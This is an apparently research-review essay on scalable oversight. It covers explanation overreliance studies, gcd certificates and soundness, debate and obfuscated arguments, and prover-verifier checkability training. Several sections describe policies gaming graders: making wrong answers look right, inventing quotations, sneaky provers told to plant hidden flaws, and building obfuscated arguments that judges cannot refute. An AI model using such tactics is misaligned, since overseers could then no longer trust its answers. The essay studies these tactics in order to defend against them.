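Two methods worked, and both added information that the original justification lacked. For mathematics, the rewriting model compared an answer with several other attempts at the same problem and wrote any disagreements into the text as doubts. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 for every model on both collections. Judges caught 61% of the wrong GSM8K answers from Tulu that they had accepted when shown without a justification, up from 42%. Some of the benefit came from judges becoming more suspicious overall. With Llama 3.1 on MATH500,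 they caught about 11 percentage points more of the wrong answers in both groups, but they also rejected more right answers, by 5 points in one group and 2 in the other.

Comparing attempts didn't reliably help with factual questions, where several attempts can easily repeat the same false belief. For these, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim, and the rewriting model inserted a visible note wherever a claim was false or impossible to verify. This raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086, a surprisingly small gain given that the notes put a second grader's verdicts into the answer. A developer with such a good fact-checker could instead use it directly as the grader.

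### People checking AI answers

Studies of people had raised similar doubts well before these experiments. By the early 2020s, several had found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right. Researchers call agreement with a wrong AI *overreliance*, and a grader's false-positive rate measures how often it happens.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that overreliance isn't an inevitable weakness of human thinking, because people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task alone and the ease of just agreeing. In many earlier studies, reading the explanation took about as much work as solving the problem, so it gave people little reason to check. The researchers tested their account in five studies in which 731 people worked with a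 simulated AI to solve mazes. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, but on harder ones they reduced it, and more so when they were easier to follow. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced it. These results fit the idea of legibility well, since explanations helped when they made checking easier than solving.

Most explanations in prose don't make checking so easy. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, divided among five conditions, to decide whether tricky factual claims were true. Those who read an explanation by ChatGPT were right 74% of the time and took one minute per claim. Those who read Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time and took two and a half minutes. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for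 those who read the passages.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a newer study, allows a similar breakdown. High school graduates judged a model's answers to Indian engineering entrance exam questions that were too hard for most of them to solve. Some saw only the answer, and others also saw the model's reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, or an argument for the answer written afterwards.

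The following rough comparison uses d′ calculated from the average rates in the two studies. In Si and colleagues' conditions where people didn't see ChatGPT's verdict, "accepted" means that their own judgment matched it.

| What people saw | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Discrimination | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points | 0.25 |
| Claim and Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 points | 0.91 |
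| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points | 0.74 |
| Exam answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 0.16 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 0.39 |
| Answer and argument for it | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 0.44 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 0.57 |

For the factual claims, the passages helped graders tell right from wrong more than the explanation did, even though accuracy was nearly equal. The exam results are more favourable to explanations than the study's summary, which describes reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, whereas a purely persuasive text would have raised both. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, and the improvement in discrimination is only about one and a half times its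 standard error, so the results don't firmly support either description.

In the exam study, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 59% of answers correctly with the trace and 47% without it. People who said they already knew the answer did worse with the trace, judging 64% correctly compared with 80% without it. The groups were small, so these numbers are unreliable, but their direction agrees with the results of Vasconcelos and colleagues and with those for the mathematics students, who already judged well and gained nothing from justifications.

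*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives the clearest recent example of explanations helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. It used questions from the American law school admission test. When people saw only an AI's answer, they agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the right answer 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. When they also saw the model's explanation, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Explanations by human experts helped less. Legibility should improve both figures, though even with the model's explanation people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Explanations may work well for logic puzzles because the question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument.

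### Length, confidence and what readers like

Longer explanations often work no better than rewrite Z. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), needs no threshold and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models had information about their likely errors that their explanations didn't convey.

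In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped people separate right answers from wrong ones, which seems to conflict with the failure of hedging in the v_bal experiments. Differences between the two studies could explain this. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so a hedge was quite informative, and most of their readers knew too little to judge the explanation by its content. They also assembled the matched condition afterwards, by keeping only the judgments in which the wording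 happened to fit the model's confidence. No participant read a series of consistently honest hedges, and people who did might learn to use them better.

Readers' preferences are a poor substitute for any of these measurements. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning in six formats. All of the reasoning had reached the right answer before the researchers planted errors in some of it. The most popular format set out a plan and then carried it out. People who read it found the planted error 57% of the time and reported errors in 19% of correct solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, which fewer people preferred, they found the error 95% of the time and reported errors in 8% of correct solutions. The false-alarm rates would fit five false alarms in 26 and two in 26, so that difference could be chance, but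 the difference in finding errors is less likely to be.

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to design reasoning that readers could check. Each step stated its goal, assumptions and result so that readers could verify it separately, and they could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. The 37 people who used this format judged 62% of solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the 43 who read ordinary reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant. They still found their format more useful and easier to use than the other group found theirs, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have adopted it. Making every step self-contained tripled the length of the solutions, and Schröppel suspects that the extra reading cancelled out the format's benefit.

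### Where the test falls short

All these experiments require someone to know which answers are right, and developers often don't. They usually test the grader on solved problems and then use it on unsolved ones, which is reasonable if the errors in both are of the same kind. Researchers who plant a single error in a sound solution know exactly where it is, but a trained policy's errors are the ones its grader missed. Results can also fail to carry over between subjects. For example, the results of comparing several attempts did not carry over from mathematics to factual questions. For advice or open-ended research, where developers depend most on judges, there may be no test of this kind.

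A result from one grader also may not hold for another. When Chen and colleagues added the longest account of checking to recommendations with unlabelled reviews, the share of correct recommendations that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rejected rose from 58% to 96%. For two Claude Opus models, the same text raised that share by only 8 and 11 percentage points. A developer who tested only with Qwen3-Next would have banned such accounts, while one who tested only with either Claude model would have considered them nearly harmless.

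Results also depend on which answers the test includes. People were 8 points more accurate with ChatGPT's explanation than with the Wikipedia passages on claims that ChatGPT got right, but 19 points less accurate on claims that it got wrong. At those rates, the explanation gives people higher overall accuracy only if ChatGPT is right more than about 70% of the time. In the experiment it was right 78% of the time. Discrimination and d′ don't depend on the share of wrong answers, so they are safer to compare across studies than accuracy, but they do depend on the kinds of wrong answers in the test. For example, numbered steps will look more useful in a sample full of arithmetic slips than in one full of misread questions.

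The most serious problem for training is that a feature that separates right answers from wrong ones may stop doing so once the policy is rewarded for using it. The notes of doubt that helped judges catch wrong mathematics answers came from a separate rewriting model that wasn't rewarded based on the verdict. A policy rewarded for acceptance would soon learn to leave them out. Some features should stay informative for longer. Any answer can have numbered steps, but a policy that gives the wrong jacket price of 96 can include the line that checks it by taking 20% off only if it prints false arithmetic or a result that doesn't match the price tag.

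Developers therefore have to repeat the test on answers written after training, as Zhou did with a frozen judge. Suppose the policy in the first example learns to produce rewrite X, then learns to make its wrong answers look like its right ones, so that the grader accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead of 20%. The policy is now producing rewrite Y. It is still right 80% of the time, but its average score has risen from 0.76 to 0.88, and a developer watching only the score would think the policy had improved.

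## Whether the two can be told apart in principle

The tests described so far take a batch of answers and someone who knows which ones are right. A grader at work usually has one answer and no key. The following argument concludes that such a grader can't tell, however closely it studies the answer, whether the answer persuades by legitimate means:

1. A grader that can't establish correctness alone has to respond to features of the text.
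2. A feature is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers can't carry it as cheaply as right ones.
3. Whether wrong answers can carry it depends on what other writers could have produced, which the grader can't see in the text.

The conclusion holds for graders that only read. Graders that check what they read can sometimes escape it.

### What makes a feature evidence

The first premise does not cover graders that can solve the problem themselves, such as Zhou's judge, which wrote its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. For other graders, the premise is hard to deny, as long as "features" includes whatever a grader can find out by working on the text, such as whether a subtraction is correct.

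The second premise rests on a piece of probability theory that Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied to salesmen, shareholders and bidders at auctions. For graded answers it becomes

odds of being right, given the feature = odds before × (share of right answers with the feature ÷ share of wrong answers with it).

Suppose half of all answers are right, and a line of checking appears in 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The odds that an answer with the line is right are then 9 to 1. If the line appears in 90% of both, the odds stay at 1 to 1, and the line is what Milgrom calls neutral news.

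Strictly, this makes the second premise too strong, because a feature that is easy to add to wrong answers is still evidence of correctness while few wrong answers have it. But the premise is roughly right for a policy trained against the grader for long enough, since training makes whatever the grader rewards more common.

How easily a wrong answer can include a feature also depends on what the grader does with that feature. An invented citation, such as *Bowers v. Hardy* in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, is easy to write. If the grader looks citations up, the policy has to cite a real case that supports its wrong answer, and it may not find one.

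### A certificate for 6

In some cases, a wrong answer can't have the feature that convinces the grader, however much effort goes into it. The greatest common divisor (gcd) of 84 and 30 is the largest whole number that divides both. Suppose a policy answers 6 and adds the line 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. The grader confirms that 6 divides 84 and 30, and that −84 + 90 is 6. These checks prove the answer is correct, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides −84 and 90, so it divides their sum, 6, and can't be larger than 6.

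The added line is a certificate, a short text that lets a grader confirm the answer without repeating the work of finding it. The false answers 3 and 12 have no certificate, for different reasons:

| Claimed gcd | Divides 84 and 30? | Equals 84a + 30b for some whole numbers a and b? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | No, because every such sum is a multiple of 6 |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, with a = −1 and b = 3 |
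| 12 | No, because 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5 | Yes, with a = −2 and b = 6 |

A grader that made only one of the two checks would accept one of the false answers, but no false answer can pass both checks, however skilled its author.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a model with 6.3 million parameters to write certificates of this kind for pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Trained only to give the gcd, the model was right 99.8% of the time. Trained on examples that included certificates, it was right 98.8% of the time but gave a valid certificate for only 60.3% of the test questions, so it answered more than a third of them correctly without proving the answer. Adding intermediate steps to the training examples raised the share of proved answers to 96%.

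### Completeness and soundness

The gcd certificate is a simple case of an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with much less computing power. The verifier here is a short program that a person has written and analysed, not a trained model. Write F(x) for the correct answer to question x. Amit and colleagues require two things of a verifier:

- **Completeness.** There is an honest prover P* such that, for every question x, the verifier accepts F(x) with probability 1 after interacting with P*.
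- **Soundness.** For every prover P, every question x and every wrong answer y, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s after interacting with P.

The number s is the soundness error, and for the gcd checks it is 0. Soundness covers every prover, including one that knows exactly how the verifier works and has unlimited computing power, so it is a much stronger guarantee than a low false-positive rate in a test. A measured rate can rise as the policy trains, as it did in the experiments of Wen and colleagues and of Zhou, but a sound verifier's false-positive rate can't exceed s before or after training.

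Soundness also gives the grader a way around the third premise. The premise is true of the text, since the line 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6 doesn't mention other writers. But the grader also knows a theorem about the two checks, and could have known it before the answer arrived. It follows from the theorem that no other writer could have certified 3 or 12.

Whether an answer is legitimate therefore depends on both the answer and the grader's procedure. A hurried judge that accepts any claimed gcd accompanied by a correct equation would accept 6 with its certificate, but it would also accept 12 with the correct equation 84 × (−2) + 30 × 6 = 12. For this judge, the equation has much the same effect as the boast of retail experience in the jacket problem.

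### Questions the prover can't predict

A certificate is a finished text that the verifier only has to check. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares this to reading a proof in a book. Interaction adds questions that the prover can't predict. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organizer reviewing a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/J.

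That guarantee disappears if the organizer announces the chosen requirement in advance, because the writer can then fix that requirement and leave the rest broken. A record of the conversation might read the same whether or not the organizer announced it. Someone who finds the record later and doesn't know how the organizer chose learns only that one requirement holds.

Classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but no human grader is infallible. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on an "effective verifier", one able to confirm valid responses and spot errors before fatigue sets in. Zhang and colleagues instead allow for human mistakes. Their bound on the chance of accepting a false claim depends on how often each check can pass a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. The bound holds whatever the model writes and whatever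 came earlier in the conversation.

Adding checks protects against false claims but also makes it more likely that a true claim will be rejected by mistake. If an organizer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of carrying out 20 checks without a mistake is about 67%. A model's fluent reply to "why?" may help the organizer decide what to check next, but only a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim provides evidence for accepting the claim.

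It is even harder to establish that a trained verifier is reliable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, call a verifier sound if it gives a score of 0 to every possible wrong solution. They prove that the verifier is sound at the equilibrium of a certain training game, but a real training run only approximates that equilibrium. Testing the verifier on a sample of solutions cannot confirm that it is sound, because the sample may miss a wrong solution that fools it.

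Kim and Lee also object to Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness, which requires the prover to be right as well as convincing. A model can be wrong on some problems and still give checkable proofs on the others, so Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions. The gcd model is an example of why this separation is useful. Its accuracy hardly changed while the share of answers it could prove rose by more than 35 points.

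### Claims with no short check

Most questions people ask a model have no certificate, meaning a short proof that the answer is correct. A single trial would refute the claim that no trial has ever tested a drug on children, but no short proof can confirm it. A judgment that a shadow on an X-ray is harmless may rest on thousands of earlier cases, and a mistaken judgment would look the same to a reader.

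In *Debate update*, a 2020 account of experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The experts may rely on concepts they trust from long experience rather than from any argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a step-by-step argument can exist but be much too long for a model to write, even when another model could follow a short version.

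The grader then has to rely on trust, and the best basis for trust is the writer's record, which a single answer doesn't show. The three-premise argument succeeds completely in this case. Someone who has only the answer can't tell a justified "harmless" from a bluff.

### Facts chosen by an interested party

Milgrom proved that under certain conditions a sceptical reader can force a writer who presents true but selective evidence to disclose everything. The text alone may not reveal the selection. Every fact in the supplier recommendation was accurate, and nothing in the text showed that the late deliveries had been left out.

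Suppose four suppliers deliver on time 97%, 87%, 77% and 67% of the time, and each may publish its figure or keep quiet, but can't lie. If all keep quiet, a buyer expects the average, 82%, so the suppliers at 97% and 87% do better by publishing. The buyer then expects 72% from the two that remain, so the supplier at 77% publishes too. That leaves only the supplier at 67%, so the buyer can learn all four figures by assuming the worst about whatever the suppliers leave out.

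Economists call this unravelling. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that it works because better sellers can disclose things that worse sellers couldn't truthfully copy. This is the second premise again, which holds here because of fraud laws and held for the gcd because of arithmetic.

The conditions are demanding. Reports can't be false, but the policies Wen and colleagues studied invented quotations. Disclosure has to cost nothing. The buyer also has to be able to tell when the seller is holding something back, which in Milgrom's model amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A grader can treat missing delivery records as bad news only if they know such records exist.

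Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only k of N facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the k best. The buyer then assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one shown, which is sensible but leaves much unknown. The buyer in this model at least knows N. Milgrom suggests studying a seller whose stock of facts the buyer can't verify, which is the case that best fits a language model, but leaves it unexplored. If only one fact in ten about a bad supplier is favourable, three facts picked at random will all be favourable about once in a thousand times. A model that looks through 100 such facts will find at least three favourable ones more than 99% of the time, and its recommendation could be identical to one based on three facts picked at random.

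Scepticism can also lead to wrong judgements. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), a Columbia Law School site, cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. A customer who assumed that an undisclosed rating was a bad one would have avoided the cleanest restaurants. Similarly, a grader that assumes an answer without working is hiding something will reject the bare answer of 100 in the jacket problem.

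### A flaw that nobody can find

Unlike selective evidence, a long argument can leave nothing out and still be impossible to judge. Barnes and Christiano were testing debate, in which two parties argue for opposing answers before a less expert judge. Debaters split a disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one to dispute, and repeat until they reach a claim the judge can decide. Barnes and Christiano hoped that an honest debater could always steer the debate toward the flaw in a dishonest argument.

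That hope failed in debates about physics problems, where a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments and describe how to make one. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then repeats the process for that subclaim. After enough rounds, the argument probably contains several false claims substantial enough to support almost anything, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false.

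Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers. A quick test can establish that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Any such number must have a factor no larger than its square root, which for 8,051 (83 × 97) is just under 90. A dishonest debater could claim that 8,051 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. Anyone with a calculator can find which half is false. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, an opponent who could always identify the false half could keep halving the range until they found a factor. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor it on an ordinary computer, so the opponent can only reply that one of the claims must be wrong.

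A dishonest debater can make the same reply to an honest argument that an honest debater makes to a dishonest one. The judge will find that every step checked in the honest argument is right, but so is almost every step checked in the dishonest one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random will miss it 95% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime number trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that searching for factors is hard and testing a proof is much easier. They found no such warning sign in the physics arguments, because the honest ones were also long and an error in any of many steps could have undermined them. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would find a flaw, either because the argument is small enough or because overturning it would take many errors.

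### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover still splits the claim into subclaims, but the opponent, called the estimator, only has to state how probable each subclaim is instead of finding the false one. The prover must then pick a subclaim and state whether the estimate is too high or too low, and earns a reward proportional to the estimate's error.

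Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which 90% is only 10 points off, so the reward is small. If the prover hides the flaw equally well when splitting that subclaim, the next error is at most 1 point. The prover therefore gets almost no reward for an obfuscated argument. But if the estimator wrongly doubts a true claim, an honest prover can follow the doubt down to a question that a human judge settles, where the reward is large enough to outweigh earlier losses.

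This works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority means discrediting a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If 50 studies out of 99 are favourable, discrediting any one of the 50 is enough, so ρ is 50. An argument that needs all q of its steps has a ρ of q. A long mathematical proof is therefore about as unstable as an argument can be, and a grader can rely on it only by checking every step, as proof assistants do.

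When an argument is unstable, the prover loses on average even if the conclusion is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both rest on unstable steps. The new rules prevent obfuscated arguments from winning, but they also reject honest arguments with the same instability unless the prover can find a stable way to make the same case. The main theorem in their first preprint had an error in how it defined stability, which three of them later found and corrected.

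The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove that weakness in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their version, the opponent either shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate at once, or picks a subclaim at random with carefully chosen probabilities. Suppose the prover falsely claims that two thirds of the drug studies are sound and favourable when fewer than half are. The prover must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies, so a study picked at random from those it called sound and favourable exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time.

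Catching a lie in an argument with d levels of subclaims takes roughly ρ^d attempts. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 64 attempts, while the argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom if every claim splits into 99. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using the judge's answers without any information about how the judge reached them. Better debating rules alone won't extend the class of arguments that a judge can safely accept.

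### How far the distinction holds

The case for a principled distinction is based on soundness. A fixed grading procedure has a definite maximum rate at which any writer could get wrong answers accepted, even if nobody has calculated it. The lower this rate is, the stronger the evidence that an accepted answer is correct. This account explains why the gcd certificate and the boast seem so different to anyone who knows how to check the certificate.

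The main objection to this standard is that nearly every real grader would fail it. For any given person or trained judge, there may well be some text that would persuade them of almost anything. If so, the ceiling is close to 100% for all of them, and a careful examiner scores no better than the hurried judge. Outside mathematics and code, nobody can calculate the ceiling anyway, because people don't follow a fixed procedure and there is no limit to the texts they could be shown.

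A defender can answer by counting only the writers a grader might actually face. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do something similar when they measure the estimator's computing power relative to the prover's. With that restriction, a careful examiner again does better than a careless one, but legitimacy now depends on the state of technology. A style of argument that only sound reasoning can produce today may be easy to fake next year, just as a watermark is good evidence that a banknote is genuine only until forgers learn to copy it. This seems acceptable, since graders have to deal with the policies that exist.

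Obfuscated arguments are a harder problem for the defender, because the grader may know the procedure and the likely writers and still be unable to tell a true argument from a false one. Rejecting both keeps the false-positive rate down but doesn't distinguish them.

For the rest, developers can at least begin to measure the restricted standard. They can train a model that is rewarded only for getting wrong answers past the grader. If it succeeds 40% of the time, the highest rate at which the grader can be fooled is at least 40%. That rate may be higher, because developers can't test every possible writer to find the most persuasive liar.

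## How checkability training works

Checkability training uses two models, a prover that writes answers and a verifier that predicts which answers are correct. Developers train the prover to convince the verifier, sometimes with right answers and sometimes with wrong ones. They then show the verifier the wrong answers, marked as wrong, so that it learns to reject them, and repeat both steps.

### A prover that always argues for yes

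The method grew out of a game between two small neural networks, a prover and a verifier. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the game on pictures made of a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares. Each picture contains one plus sign, and the task is to determine whether it is blue. The prover processes the whole picture and sends the verifier a message. The verifier can examine only part of the picture, so it needs guidance on where to look, but it can ignore the message.

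The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that answer is wrong. When the plus is blue, the two do best by cooperating, and the prover can point to the plus. When the plus is red, the prover is rewarded only if the verifier makes a mistake. After training, the prover pointed to the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise to the patch that looked most like one.

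A verifier can be highly accurate in training without checking anything, because it may have learned to spot some habit in the prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or searched directly for the message most likely to get a yes. In the best of four runs, all of the verifier's yes answers were correct against the retrained prover, and 99% were correct against the optimized messages. A comparison verifier, whose prover was trained only to help it answer correctly, accepted every false claim under the same attacks.

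### Why the verifier has to move first

A player moves in this game by choosing a strategy, which for a neural network means fixing its parameters. The player who moves second can adapt to the first player's strategy. Anil and colleagues worked out the outcome of each order of play, and whether it matters if the players learn the question before or after they move.

Suppose the prover commits to a strategy first and the true answer is yes half the time. The prover's penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier will give yes a probability of zero whenever the truth is no, which makes the penalty infinite. If the prover always sends the same empty message, the verifier can do no better than give yes a probability of 50%, which makes the penalty 1. The prover therefore does better by sending nothing useful. Anil and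 colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after a tactic in political disinformation.

Most other orders of play also fail. A verifier that sees the question before picking a strategy can pick "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question, and never learn to read messages. If both players move at once, they can get stuck with the verifier ignoring every message and the prover sending bad ones, because neither gains by changing strategy alone.

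The game works when the verifier chooses its strategy first and the question arrives afterwards. For example, the verifier might commit to saying yes only if there is a blue plus where the prover points. The prover's best response is then to point to one whenever it can. In this kind of outcome, called a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier has picked its best strategy on the assumption that the prover will respond as well as it can. Anil and colleagues prove that every such equilibrium is complete and sound, provided that the verifier has at least one complete and sound strategy available. Calculating the prover's response to every possible change in the verifier takes a lot of compute, so they updated the two networks in turn and relied on the attacks to test the result.

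### The training loop

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models and school mathematics problems. Their prover writes a full solution with a final answer, and the verifier scores it. Since the prover now chooses which answer to argue for, training gives it one of two roles. The helpful prover should write convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky prover should write convincing incorrect ones. A single model plays both roles, and the prompt specifies which. The sneaky prompt includes instructions to add a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to point it out.

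Training then goes as follows:

1. The researchers split the problems, all of which have known answers, between the prover and the verifier. Neither model trains on the other's problems.
2. They train the verifier on a mix of solutions, half of them right and half wrong.
3. They freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning, giving it each role half the time.
4. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's mix, reset both models to their original parameters and go back to step 2.

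In step 2, the verifier learns to give each solution a score V, which can be any number. For one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, the loss is

−log [1/(1 + e^−(V_right − V_wrong))],

plus a small penalty on V² that keeps the scores near zero. The expression in square brackets is the one that reward models use to predict which answer a person would prefer. Here the answer key takes the person's place.

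Both models start afresh in each round and only the mix of solutions carries over, so the mix has to include old attacks. A verifier trained only on the newest wrong solutions would never see the attacks from earlier rounds, and a fresh prover could easily rediscover them. Kirchner and colleagues give every earlier round an equal share of the mix. Kim and Lee, in their later version of the game, double the weight from one round to the next, so after rounds 0 to 3 the newest solutions make up 8/15 of the mix and the oldest 1/15.

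In the theory, the leader moves first and anticipates the prover's response. The verifier also moves first in each round, but it learns from attacks that earlier provers have already made, so each new prover might find an attack that the verifier hasn't trained on.

### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. The one that worked best, signed relative convincingness, depends on how a solution compares with others. The prover writes a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role, and V′ is a solution's score minus the batch average. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let h be 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role. The reward is

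R = (2c − 1)(2h − 1)V′ if V′ is above 0, and R = −1 otherwise.

Each pair of brackets comes to 1 or −1, so together they only set the sign. A solution with V′ = +0.6 earns:

| Role | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Sneaky | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The second part of the formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A below-average score earns −1 in either role. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to the jacket problem, where the right price is 100, and their scores average 0.5. The last three columns show what each solution would earn under the three rewards.

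| Solution | V | V′ | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked 100 | 1.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Tidy 96 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Bare 100 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bare 96 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1 | −2 | −0.2 |

Under the signed reward, the tidy 96 earns −0.2 and the bare 100 earns −1, so even in the helpful role a mildly convincing wrong answer scores higher than an unconvincing right one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately, to put convincingness ahead of correctness, and found that it helped training converge. The tidy 96 still scores lower than the checked 100, and its penalty would grow if it became more convincing. At V′ = +1.5 it would earn −1.5, less than the bare 100.

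The correctness-gated reward depends first on whether a solution fits its role. A solution earns V if it is right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. Otherwise it earns −2, which is lower than the verifier's scores in practice. The bare 100 now scores well above the tidy 96.

When training rewards only convincingness, the reward is V, the verifier's score, and there are no roles. The tidy answer of 96 beats the bare answer of 100 because the verifier scores it higher. Kirchner and colleagues call this version "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

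The gated reward trained less well than the signed one, although it seems the most sensible of the three. Under the gated reward, a sneaky prover earns more for any wrong answer, however clumsy, than for any right one. It learned quickly to be wrong but more slowly to be convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles also settled into different styles, and a small model could indeed tell them apart throughout training. Most helpful solutions are right and most sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier can predict correctness from the style without learning anything about errors. The tell in the earlier game created the same problem.

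Kim and Lee use a variant of the signed reward that gives the same flat penalty of −2 to a solution that doesn't fit its role and to one that fits but scores below average.

### How a boast stops paying

In the signed and gated rewards, the answer key determines which solutions the prover should make convincing, but it doesn't distinguish good ways of convincing from bad ones. If the verifier scores the boast about retail experience higher than the line of checking, the helpful prover gets a higher reward for the boast, because both solutions give the correct price of 100.

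The answer key also supplies the labels for retraining the verifier, and these labels determine what stays convincing. If the boast persuades the verifier, the sneaky prover can learn to add it to solutions that give the wrong answer, 96. The next verifier then trains on boasts attached to both right and wrong answers. Since the boast no longer predicts which answers are right, training doesn't reward the verifier for scoring it highly. A line of checking remains useful evidence because a solution that gives 96 can't include one without a visible error.

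This retraining is the step that separates legibility from illegitimate persuasion. All three rewards encourage the prover to be convincing, and the verifier's labels tie convincingness to correctness. When the prover is rewarded only for being convincing, the labels affect the training only through this retraining.

The sneaky role supplies the convincing wrong answers that retraining needs. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates what can happen without one. A helper called Merlin shows a classifier called Arthur one piece of a picture, and Arthur has to say whether the picture is of a boat or an island. Every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin can show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur will always be right, even though neither piece is evidence of a boat or an island. An adversary called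 Morgana can fool Arthur by showing him the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then does better to answer "don't know" when shown sea or sky, so Merlin has to find a piece that distinguishes boats from islands.

The verifier can learn only from tricks that the sneaky prover finds. Kirchner and colleagues label solutions only by their final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck counts as correct, so training encourages the verifier to accept faulty reasoning. Some labels may also be wrong, because the researchers added about 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT.

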